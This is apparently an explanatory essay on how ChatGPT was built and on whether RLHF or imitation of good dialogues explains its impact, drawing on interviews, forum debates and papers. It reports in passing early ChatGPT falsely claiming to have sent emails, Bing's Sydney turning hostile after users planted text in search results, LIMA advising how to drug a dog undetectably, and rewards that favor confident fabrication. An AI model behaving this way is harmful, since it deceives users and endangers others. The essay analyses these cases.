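The dialogue format alone may have improved the data. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, said that the earlier models' task, completing a text in a nice or helpful way, was poorly defined and confused both the model and the labelers. With chat, people already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Schulman thought this gave the model a more coherent personality. A clearer task helps people write demonstrations as well as rank answers, so this benefit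 doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

Some of ChatGPT's habits seem to come from the labelers' rankings. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike said that nobody had explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but that labelers had ranked it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, added that labelers had criteria such as truthfulness, but also began to prefer other things they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be something you aren't. The reward model evidently learned this preference too strongly. OpenAI's launch post listed wordiness and the overuse of such phrases among ChatGPT's faults, and attributed them to over-optimization and to labelers' preference for long answers that looked thorough.

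Early versions of the chatbot would also claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the assistant explaining that it couldn't do such things were enough to stop this, even when the team mixed them in with all the other data. The model also stopped claiming other abilities that the examples didn't cover.

### Columbus in 2015

The launch post directly compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT on one prompt, which asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if this had happened, writing that Columbus was very excited to be there, had always wanted to visit and enjoyed his time. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506 and so could not have come, then offered to pretend that he had. It said he might be surprised by skyscrapers, smartphones and the number of people who no longer regard him as a hero.

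ChatGPT's answer is much better, and it avoids InstructGPT's tendency to accept false premises. It is also about four times as long and contains an odd mistake, the claim that Columbus would be shocked to learn that people already lived in the land he "discovered". He had met some of them in 1492.

OpenAI chose this example to advertise the new model and did not say which of the models it called InstructGPT had written the other answer. The improvement could have come from conversations written by labelers that corrected a false premise, from rankings that favored such corrections or from a better base model. The samples OpenAI chose could also make ChatGPT look better than it usually was. In another sample from the post, ChatGPT asks a programmer for more context before trying to fix some code, but OpenAI admits in its list of limitations that the model usually guesses what the user meant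 instead of asking.

### From WebGPT to a research preview

Schulman traced ChatGPT back to WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a browser. People usually have follow-up questions, and the model sometimes needs to ask what they mean, so his team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. They built it on GPT-3.5 and soon found that it was good at helping with code. Browsing became less important because the model had already learned so much. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) gives a somewhat different origin, in which a team wanted to use reinforcement learning to make language models easier to direct and thought a chatbot would suit the method because conversation provides constant feedback.

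Meanwhile OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-4, which Schulman said finished training in August 2022. He said the first fine-tuned versions, which used the data and methods of the instruction-following models, excited everyone, and people at OpenAI "forgot about chat for a little while". These versions occasionally gave amazing answers but were unreliable. The chat team later combined the instruction data with the conversations. Schulman found the chat models easier to use and more sensible about their own limits.

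The makers' accounts of the early testers, all given after the launch had succeeded, don't entirely agree. Schulman told Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and family members tried the chatbot and "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) puts the number of testers at about 50, of whom roughly 10%, or about five people, used it every day. Two of these daily users, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build specialized chatbots for professionals, but lacked the right data. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, had a warmer memory of the private test and told Heaven that it had given the team confidence.

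Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4 or at least a more polished product, especially after Meta had to withdraw Galactica. Schulman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to release early, and Schulman made the decision in mid-November. OpenAI called ChatGPT a free "research preview" and said it wanted feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. The team considered the risk acceptable because GPT-3.5 was already on the API and their limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

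In an internal poll, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When someone suggested a million, others called this wildly optimistic. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours of the launch, and Kahn and The Verge both report that ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

Estimates for the following weeks vary. The Verge gives more than 30 million users after two months, while analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. OpenAI's later figures count weekly users, with 300 million at the end of 2024 and about 1.2 billion by December 2026, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). About one in twelve of them now pays. This later growth is weak evidence about the training in 2022, because OpenAI has replaced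 the underlying model many times.

### RLHF or good dialogues

In January 2023, Paul Christiano defended his early work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people concerned with AI safety thought the method had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation learning "works nearly as well".

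Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, was baffled that anyone could say this right after ChatGPT, "where approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF". He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

Habryka's claim about the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is wrong if taken literally. OpenAI had also trained a new base model on text and code, paid for demonstrations and conversations, and put the model on a free web page. It had been selling instruction-following models trained without RLHF since 2021. Habryka also said that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, was the only other laboratory focused on AI capabilities that had its own RLHF system. But DeepMind had by then published GopherCite and Sparrow, which both used RLHF. Habryka might not count these as independent, since Geoffrey Irving, who had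 led OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind.

Habryka made a better argument about what RLHF makes practical. Good demonstrations are hard to produce, and he thought it would have been much harder to control a chatbot's behavior in detail with them alone. In particular, he doubted that demonstrations alone could keep a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. To write a demonstration, a labeler has to anticipate the situation and show a good way to handle it, whereas a labeler ranking replies only has to recognize the objectionable one and place it last.

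Christiano answered that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised fine-tuning on "good dialogs". He thought three other things mattered much more. OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly with users, whereas its earlier models were for developers. It had also made the model easy to access. Finally, the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so many people discovered several years of progress at once. He expected the public to notice eventually anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

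Christiano thought that demonstrations give a developer finer control over what the model learns about controversial replies, although he agreed that supervised fine-tuning works less well. He thought earlier chatbots failed mainly because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

As evidence, Christiano pointed to the real but modest difference he saw between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Tests of the two models partly support him, since text-davinci-003 wrote better but was not much more capable. Neither was mainly a chat model, though, so comparing them can't show how well a chatbot trained on good dialogues would have done.

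Schulman later gave an answer close to Christiano's, but with a condition. Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made "something decently close", but not with a single round of training on purely human-written data. Without reinforcement learning, they would have needed several rounds of supervised fine-tuning in which people edited the model's own answers. He explained that even high-quality human writing is hard for a model to fit perfectly, because the model may not be able to produce it.

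Schulman was the lead inventor of PPO, so he had no obvious motive to play down reinforcement learning, and he knew the models better than anyone else in the dispute. Still, his answer was a guess that no experiment had tested. His answer also narrows the disagreement, because Christiano's "good dialogs" would have had to include corrected answers from successive versions of the model. People would then be choosing and improving the model's answers, as with FeedME, and this is part of what makes RLHF effective. Schulman said that this procedure "looks a bit more like RL".

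### The interface and the base model

Another participant in the thread rejected Habryka's explanation and offered a simpler one, that ChatGPT was free and had a convenient chat interface. The participant expected that a typical journalist or investor would have been about equally impressed by a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompts if OpenAI had put it on the same web page.

The OpenAI researchers who spoke to Heaven partly supported this view. Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year and ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable. Schulman said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between the models, but ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Few people had tried the earlier models. Documents that Kahn saw projected OpenAI's total revenue for 2022 at just under $30 million, which suggests a small market of developers and businesses.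 ChatGPT was probably the first strong language model that most of the public had used.

But a free chat page was not enough by itself. Meta had opened BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August, and it attracted far less interest. OpenAI had also demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in the year, to almost no reaction, though the audience could only watch. Most of the friends and family who had free access to an early version of ChatGPT didn't use it daily.

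Brockman's testers didn't know what to ask, and they hadn't seen other people's conversations. After the launch, Schulman saw his Twitter feed fill up with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers. He told Manke that people showed one another how to use the chatbot and got ideas from watching, which he called a positive feedback effect. This may explain why the small test predicted the public reaction so badly. The testers may also have been a poor sample, since friends of OpenAI's staff may have seen similar models before, or the model may have improved between the test and the launch.

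Others in the thread thought the most important improvements had come before RLHF. One person who used OpenAI's models most days said the big step had been from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and that the gain from text-davinci-003 was much less clear. That supports the case that a better base model explained the improvement, but OpenAI had also added supervised training at the same step. Another had been unimpressed by his conversations with text-davinci-002, but found ChatGPT qualitatively better after briefly using it on the day of its release. He admitted he might have prompted the older model badly. A third thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying.

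Setting the main systems side by side shows why the argument is so hard to settle:

| System | Base model | Trained mainly on dialogue | RLHF | Free public chat page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | No | No | No |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | No | No | No |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | No | Yes | No |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta's own | Yes | No | Yes, in the US |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

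Every other system differs from ChatGPT in at least two columns. Text-davinci-003 comes closest, and Schulman thought it would have been "decently close" to ChatGPT with a chat interface, although it was better at poetry and worse at facts and at knowing its own limits. ChatGPT's advantage in facts and knowing its limits probably comes from the conversational data, which Fedus also said had a big positive effect. Text-davinci-003 had been out for only two days when ChatGPT appeared, so its failure to cause a sensation is weak evidence that RLHF made little difference.

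### Average answers and bad answers

Habryka returned to the argument when Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in early 2023. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, sometimes became hostile to users. The writer known as Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, Sydney was what a company got from the next best method, and it was not a viable product.

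Even if the guess was right, this is not strong evidence, because Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing ran on one of its "next-generation" models, which Microsoft had customized for search. Sydney could also read web pages, and Gwern noted that some users planted text in search results to influence it. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with supervised training alone, Sydney would still fail far worse than ChatGPT.

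One participant in the exchange raised a point that the earlier comparisons had missed, guessing that RLHF does only a little more than supervised fine-tuning to produce good answers but a lot more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about the worst answers, since a few offensive ones can force it to withdraw the product. Gwern similarly argued that accuracy on ordinary test questions is a poor guide to how a model will behave when thousands of people try to provoke it. Christiano's estimate of a "modest" difference and Habryka's of a large one could then both be right, because they would be measuring different things. But a user who asks for five drafts and keeps the best, as another participant did, can ignore the bad answers.

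To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to change them one at a time. It could have given two equally skilled teams the same GPT-3.5 model and the same number of hours, with one team writing and correcting dialogues for supervised fine-tuning and the other ranking replies for RLHF. It could then have randomly assigned new users to one of the two chatbots on the same free page, and recorded how many came back and how often each chatbot gave a reply bad enough to embarrass the company. Repeating the test with GPT-3 would measure the effect of the base model, and offering the same chatbot only through the paid API would measure the effect of free access. No public comparison separates the causes this cleanly. Popularity would still be hard to measure, because ChatGPT spread through shared conversations, and people assigned to the weaker chatbot would have seen screenshots from the stronger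 one.

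## Whether imitating good answers would have been enough

Christiano thought supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have given OpenAI a chatbot with much the same effect as ChatGPT. Other researchers have argued that imitation has faults that better demonstrations can't fix. Unlike supervised imitation, RLHF trains the model on answers it wrote itself and scores those answers. A developer can train a model on its own answers without scoring them, so it matters which of the two changes each argument supports.

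### Judging is easier than writing

People can often recognize a better answer than they could write, which is how WebGPT's selected answers beat those of its human demonstrators. Judging answers may also be easier for a model to learn than writing them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give the example of a maze. A model can score a route by learning only that good routes reach the exit without passing through a wall, but to produce one it has to learn which way to turn at every point.

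A reward model learns only from the labelers' comparisons, so its scores for new answers add no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues proved that if the reward model and the language model can represent the same preferences, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF produces the same model as training directly on the comparisons. In practice, though, using a reward model usually works better, and the researchers tried to find out why.

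The experiment trained small open models called Pythia to summarize Reddit posts, using comparison data from OpenAI's summarization work. One version was trained directly on the labelers' pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely without a separate reward model. For the second version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them. The best and worst summaries then became a new pair for DPO. This second version had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o. Extra training steps didn't explain the difference, and nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped.

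Swamy and colleagues then made judging as hard as writing. When the summaries were two words long, the advantage shrank to about one point. When the score was the word overlap with one particular reference summary, which a judge would have to know, the advantage disappeared. A reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries also picked the best of several about as well as one that matched it in size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

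This is good evidence that a separate judge helps a developer who already has comparisons. But both versions trained on comparisons, so the experiment did not test whether rewards work better than demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues cite similar results for rewards from automatic checks, including *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu and colleagues (2025).

### Demonstrations carry no negative feedback

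Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote that he had been puzzled for a while about why demonstrations weren't enough. A common complaint is that imitation penalizes a good answer that is worded differently from the demonstration. Goldberg found this intuitive but not very convincing, because supervised fine-tuning works well in practice.

He was more impressed by an argument from learning theory. Demonstrations show a learner what to do but not what is wrong, so a careless teacher can leave it with a mistaken rule by omitting the examples that would refute it. A learner that can try an answer and be told it is wrong will eventually drop the rule. InstructGPT had probably learned such a rule when it offered theories about why people should eat socks after meditating. If every question in the demonstrations has a true premise, the rule "accept the premise"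 fits all of them. One low score for an answer about socks would count against that rule.

Supervised fine-tuning does make other answers less likely, since probabilities have to add up to 1. But it doesn't distinguish bad alternatives from good ones. A developer might try to add negative feedback by treating the demonstration as the good answer and whatever the model writes as the bad one. Swamy and colleagues show that in the simplest version of this method, the additional term has no effect on average. Write ∇ for the direction in which the model's parameters have to move to raise a quantity fastest. Averaged over the model's own answers, the push on their log probabilities is

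Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

When all possible answers have the same score, the pushes on their probabilities sum to zero, because the probabilities always total 1. Different scores give the pushes different weights, so they no longer cancel. The argument from negative feedback therefore favors using a reward, even a crude one that only marks answers as good or bad.

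### A model's own mistakes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to continue text written by people, but when the model is used, it has to continue its own text. Suppose it has a 1% chance at each token of writing something no demonstrator would have written. The chance of writing 100 tokens without such an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After an error, the model is continuing a kind of text it wasn't trained on, so further errors become more likely.

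In the worst case, a mistake at one token spoils every token after it. If the error rate per token is ε and the answer has T tokens, the expected number of spoiled tokens is about εT²/2, so doubling the length quadruples that number. A model that practices on its own text can learn how to continue after a mistake.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that this reasoning carries over from robots to language models. A robot that drifts off the road can steer back, but a language model normally can't delete a token. The model can still write that the last step was wrong and try again, so the benefit is smaller for language models but doesn't disappear.

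Newer theory raises a more serious objection to the argument about a model's own mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that if the demonstrations are free of errors and the model can match the demonstrator exactly, no method does better than ordinary imitation in the worst case, and imitation has no penalty that grows with the length of the answer. So if the argument is right, it must be because the demonstrations are flawed or the model can't match the demonstrator.

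Sriraman and colleagues studied how many flawed demonstrations a model needs to match what an expert would do without errors. They assumed that the expert makes an error at each step with probability η. For an answer of H steps, the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᴴ. With a 20% error rate and 31 steps, only about one demonstration in a thousand (0.8³¹) contains no errors.

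The alternative is to let the model write and ask the expert, at each point in the model's text, what should come next. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls this online imitation and calls supervised fine-tuning offline imitation. Neither uses a reward. In on-policy distillation, a common form of online imitation, the expert is another language model. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the amount of expert advice online imitation needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the answer.

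They tested this with small models that added 31 numbers and gave the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate steps. When the expert made no errors, most methods worked, and supervised fine-tuning learned fastest. They then gave the expert a 20% chance of error at each token and corrupted everything after its first error. Supervised fine-tuning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert, while their own online imitation method reached perfect accuracy.

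Standard on-policy distillation failed too. The student chooses its tokens partly at random, which adds errors to the text the expert responds to. In the new method, the student always chooses its most likely token. As long as that text stays correct, the expert's next-token prediction is right four times in five, and the student can learn the majority answer.

The researchers also trained a 270-million-parameter student model on grade-school mathematics, using a one-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Every form of online imitation beat supervised fine-tuning when the teacher was at its normal setting, where it solved 60% of the problems. When they made the teacher so random that it solved none, the student still learned something useful with only one variant of their method. These experiments were small and used artificial errors, but they show that a model can benefit greatly from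 training on its own text without any reward.

OpenAI could not easily have done this for InstructGPT. The expert has to comment on every token the model writes, which is easy for a stronger model but exhausting for a person, and no model that followed instructions better was available to teach it. Schulman suggested a rougher version that people can manage, in which they edit the model's answers.

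### When the writer knows more than the model

The best-known argument concerns facts. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI gave supervised training as one reason invented answers were hard to prevent, because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows" rather than on what the demonstrator knows. Goldberg explained this at length in April 2023, crediting a talk by John Schulman. Versions of the argument go back to at least 2021.

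Suppose a labeler writes the correct answer to a question about who founded a small company. If the model picked up the name in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to use what it has learned. If not, the model may simply memorize the name, which does little good. Or it may learn more generally to answer unfamiliar questions with confident names, in which case, as Goldberg puts it, the training teaches it to make things up. He limits the argument to questions that the model has to answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarizing a text in the prompt, because the prompt supplies the facts, or to writing a story, because the model is supposed to invent things.

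The imitation objective leads directly to this behavior. Let *h* stand for the facts that the writer knows and the model doesn't. The model's best prediction of the writer's answer is

P(y | x) = Σ P(h | x) P(y | x, h)

where the sum runs over the possible facts. To write an answer with these probabilities, the model in effect guesses the facts and then writes as if it had known them all along. If it gives three possible founders probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, perfect imitation of an informed writer means naming the first founder half of the time, the second 30% of the time and the third 20%, always with the same confidence. It never means answering "I don't know", because the writer never had to.

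Conversely, if the labeler writes "I'm not sure" in answer to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to hold back knowledge.

A reward can depend on whether the model is right. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −2. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

This is positive only if p is greater than two-thirds.

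| Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | Answer |
| 70% | 0.1 | Answer |
| 50% | −0.5 | "I don't know" |
| 20% | −1.4 | "I don't know" |

A model that imitates an informed writer answers all four questions and averages −0.28. A model with the same knowledge that answers only the first two averages 0.2. With a penalty of *c* for a wrong answer, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With no penalty, that threshold is zero and the model does best by always guessing. So a reward that gives a point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise can also teach a model to make up answers.

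Goldberg saw two practical difficulties. If a model never writes "I don't know", reinforcement learning can't reward that answer, so developers may need to train the model on some demonstrations first. The model may also learn to say it too often. OpenAI had reported that training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly.

### Errors that labelers miss

The calculation assumes that someone notices every wrong answer. In RLHF that someone is a labeler, who may not know who founded the company either. Suppose labelers catch a wrong answer with probability *d* and otherwise treat it as right. The expected reward for answering becomes

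p + (1 − p)[(1 − d) − 2d] = 1 − 3d(1 − p)

If labelers catch every error, the model should still answer only when it is more than two-thirds sure. If they catch half, the threshold falls to one-third. If they catch a third or fewer, the expected reward for answering is at least as high as for abstaining, even when the model is almost certainly wrong.

Labelers also compare answers instead of awarding +1 and −2. For a reward model to learn these scores, labelers would have to prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 73% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 88% of the time. Labelers who find "I don't know" unhelpful and can't tell that a fluent answer is wrong will choose the fluent answer. If labelers choose it more than half of the time, the learned reward will be higher for inventing an answer than for admitting ignorance. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the launch post, writing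 that there was "currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning.

The InstructGPT experiment gives mixed evidence on whether models trained with RLHF make up information less often than supervised ones. One reader of Goldberg's essay pointed out that in a chart by Ouyang and colleagues, the supervised models made up information less often than the models trained with PPO. Another reader replied that the chart combined all the model sizes. At 175 billion parameters the supervised model did better than PPO-ptx, but at the other sizes it didn't, and PPO-ptx more often attempted the right task.

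Neither reader mentioned that the chart covered only closed-domain tasks, where the prompt supplies the facts. Goldberg's argument is about answers from memory, so these results are not evidence for or against it. On these tasks, supervised fine-tuning reduced made-up facts compared with GPT-3, and reinforcement learning did not clearly reduce them further. This counts against the broader claim that supervised fine-tuning makes models invent facts and RLHF stops them.

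### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on short factual questions, such as where a place is. A base model from Google's PaLM 2 family had to answer them from memory. The researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, each time taking its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They called a fact unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

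The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at other questions. Accuracy on the test followed a simple formula quite closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of training examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

Each unknown fact the model learned did about as much harm as a known one did good. In the worst case, a model trained for 50 passes on unknown facts only answered 56% of the test questions that the base model had always gotten right. After a few passes, the best stopping point, it still answered 96%. Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping early or leaving out the unknown facts, though stopping early is harder when the model is learning many tasks that need different amounts of training.

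Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The table compares the results of training on the original and modified versions of a set in which half of the facts were unknown, with early stopping in both cases. The last column uses the +1, 0 and −2 scoring from above.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average score |
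|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43% | 57% | 0% | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% | −0.09 |

The relabeled model gave somewhat fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. It learned this purely by imitation, so Goldberg went too far in writing that a developer must use reinforcement learning to get truthful answers. But its training answers depended on what this particular model knew, which the researchers had to find out by sampling the model's answers and checking them against an answer key. Labelers writing ordinary demonstrations don't have this information.

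*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding by Kang and colleagues. When a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, its reply resembles the replies in its training data to questions whose answers it didn't know. If those replies confidently gave a name, the model does too. This is close to the habit Goldberg predicted, and it explains why relabeling works.

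The loss of known facts may have a different cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models with up to 8 billion parameters and found a similar drop. Accuracy fell from 93% to 78% on facts the model already knew but that were not in the fine-tuning data. They then taught the model about invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes for names. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. The two kinds should have done equal harm if the model were just learning to answer regardless of what it knew.

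Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can lead the model to place Milan there too. A penalty for moving away from the model's own earlier output probabilities, similar in spirit to the KL penalty in RLHF, cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 without requiring a reward.

This undermines Gekhman and colleagues' original interpretation that the model had learned a habit of giving ungrounded answers. It doesn't settle whether imitation teaches a model to guess when it should abstain, because Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on questions the model used to get right, where abstaining would be a mistake.

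### LIMA's thousand examples

If the arguments so far are right, imitation will fall short even when the demonstrations are excellent. Unlike most developers, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used very few demonstrations, fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. They believed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style of answering.

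They had crowd workers compare LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. Workers could also call two answers equally good.

| Opponent | LIMA's answer at least as good |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 43% |

LIMA also usually beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a Stanford project that used an OpenAI model to write its training answers. Zhou and colleagues found that better answers and more varied prompts improved the models they trained, but up to sixteen times as many examples of the same kind did not.

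Christiano could point to LIMA's 65% result against text-davinci-003. Training on thirty example conversations also raised LIMA's share of excellent replies in a chat from 45% to 76%, which supports his view that good dialogues matter. But the 65% includes ties, and the two models had different base models. Zhou and colleagues didn't also train the same LLaMA model with RLHF, so their experiment can't show how much RLHF would have improved it.

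LIMA's training also drew on people's preferences through readers' votes. Of the thousand examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, where Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to each question and required a score of at least 10. Another 150 came from highly upvoted Reddit posts. Readers had therefore upvoted more than half of the demonstrations before the researchers selected them, much as FeedME kept only the answers that labelers graded highest. A model trained on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers did clearly worse, by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA is better evidence that developers can do without reinforcement learning than that they can do without human judgments of quality.

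LIMA was also less reliable than commercial chatbots. Its training data had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbor's barking dog without leaving signs, it suggested an antihistamine and discussed the dose. Zhou and colleagues warned that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. These results fit the guess, made in the dispute over ChatGPT, that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones.

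### Copying ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release, several groups fine-tuned open models on its answers. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If so, imitation would be enough for anyone who had a good model to copy, though someone would still have to build the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own copies, using base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

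Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Results on factual tests were less favorable. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, with no examples in the prompt. The targeted copies trained on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test.

| Model | Base model | Copy trained on broad conversations | Copy trained on targeted questions |
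|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 (finished model) | – | – |

The broad copies had learned ChatGPT's style. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and when ChatGPT used a list, the copy trained on the most data also used one 81% of the time. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT, but its answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly right.

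Gudibande and colleagues took their results as support for Schulman's view that fine-tuning a model on answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess. The results fit that view, but the tests measured accuracy, not how often an imitation model should have admitted ignorance. A larger base model improved the scores much more than extra imitation data did, so a good part of the gap with ChatGPT came from missing knowledge, which no reward would have supplied.

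The crowd workers' ratings also point to a risk in RLHF. A reward model trained on comparisons from people like these would have learned to give high scores to confident, well-organized mistakes. Gudibande and colleagues mention that a developer could apply RLHF to a copy, but they didn't try it. With labelers who missed this many errors, RLHF might have made the copies sound even better without making them more accurate.

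### Rewards and the model's own outputs

Each of the four arguments is based on a real weakness of supervised fine-tuning on other people's text, but these weaknesses have different remedies, none of which requires an algorithm like PPO.

| Weakness of imitation | What the remedy requires | Example without reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing well is harder than judging | Judgments of the model's answers | FeedME, best-of-n selection |
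| No negative feedback | Scores that separate good answers from bad | DPO |
| No practice after the model's own mistakes | The model's own text and an expert's corrections | Online imitation |
| Writers know more than the model | A check of which answers the model gets right | Relabeling with "I don't know" |

The arguments about judging and negative feedback support using a reward, meaning any score for an answer. Goldberg used "reinforcement learning" for every method with an external scoring function, so part of his disagreement with defenders of imitation is about what the term means. The argument about a model's own mistakes supports only the narrower conclusion that a model should train on its own outputs, and Sriraman and colleagues got that benefit without a reward.

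The argument about knowledge is the one most often given for RLHF, but it only partly supports RLHF and is a better argument for checking facts. A developer has to look at the model's own answers and also needs some way to tell which of them are true. Training on labelers' preferences involves looking at the model's answers, but it doesn't reliably identify the true ones.

Goldberg proposed having the model write its own answer and a second model score it by how well its meaning matches a human-written answer to the same prompt. This would also make a good experiment, because a developer could use one set of demonstrations in three ways: as text to imitate, as a guide for correcting the model's own attempts, and as the standard for a reward. Since the human labor would be identical, any difference in the results would come from the method.

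## How preference optimization became standard, 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT, most large developers wanted a chatbot of their own, and within two years most of them were training their chatbots on preferences. In early 2023, though, OpenAI's competitors knew that it had used RLHF but had little public evidence of how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's popularity. Meta supplied better evidence in July 2023. By then, a simpler method had also made preference optimization practical for much smaller teams.

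### The race after ChatGPT

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google regarded the chatbot as a "code red" threat to its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reassigned teams to build AI products before a conference expected in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Bloomberg later reported that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every service with more than a billion users, according to The Decoder.

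These decisions were about a competitor's product, and nothing in the reports indicates that Google had concluded anything about RLHF. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023. The first version ran on LaMDA, for which Google had described only supervised training on ratings.

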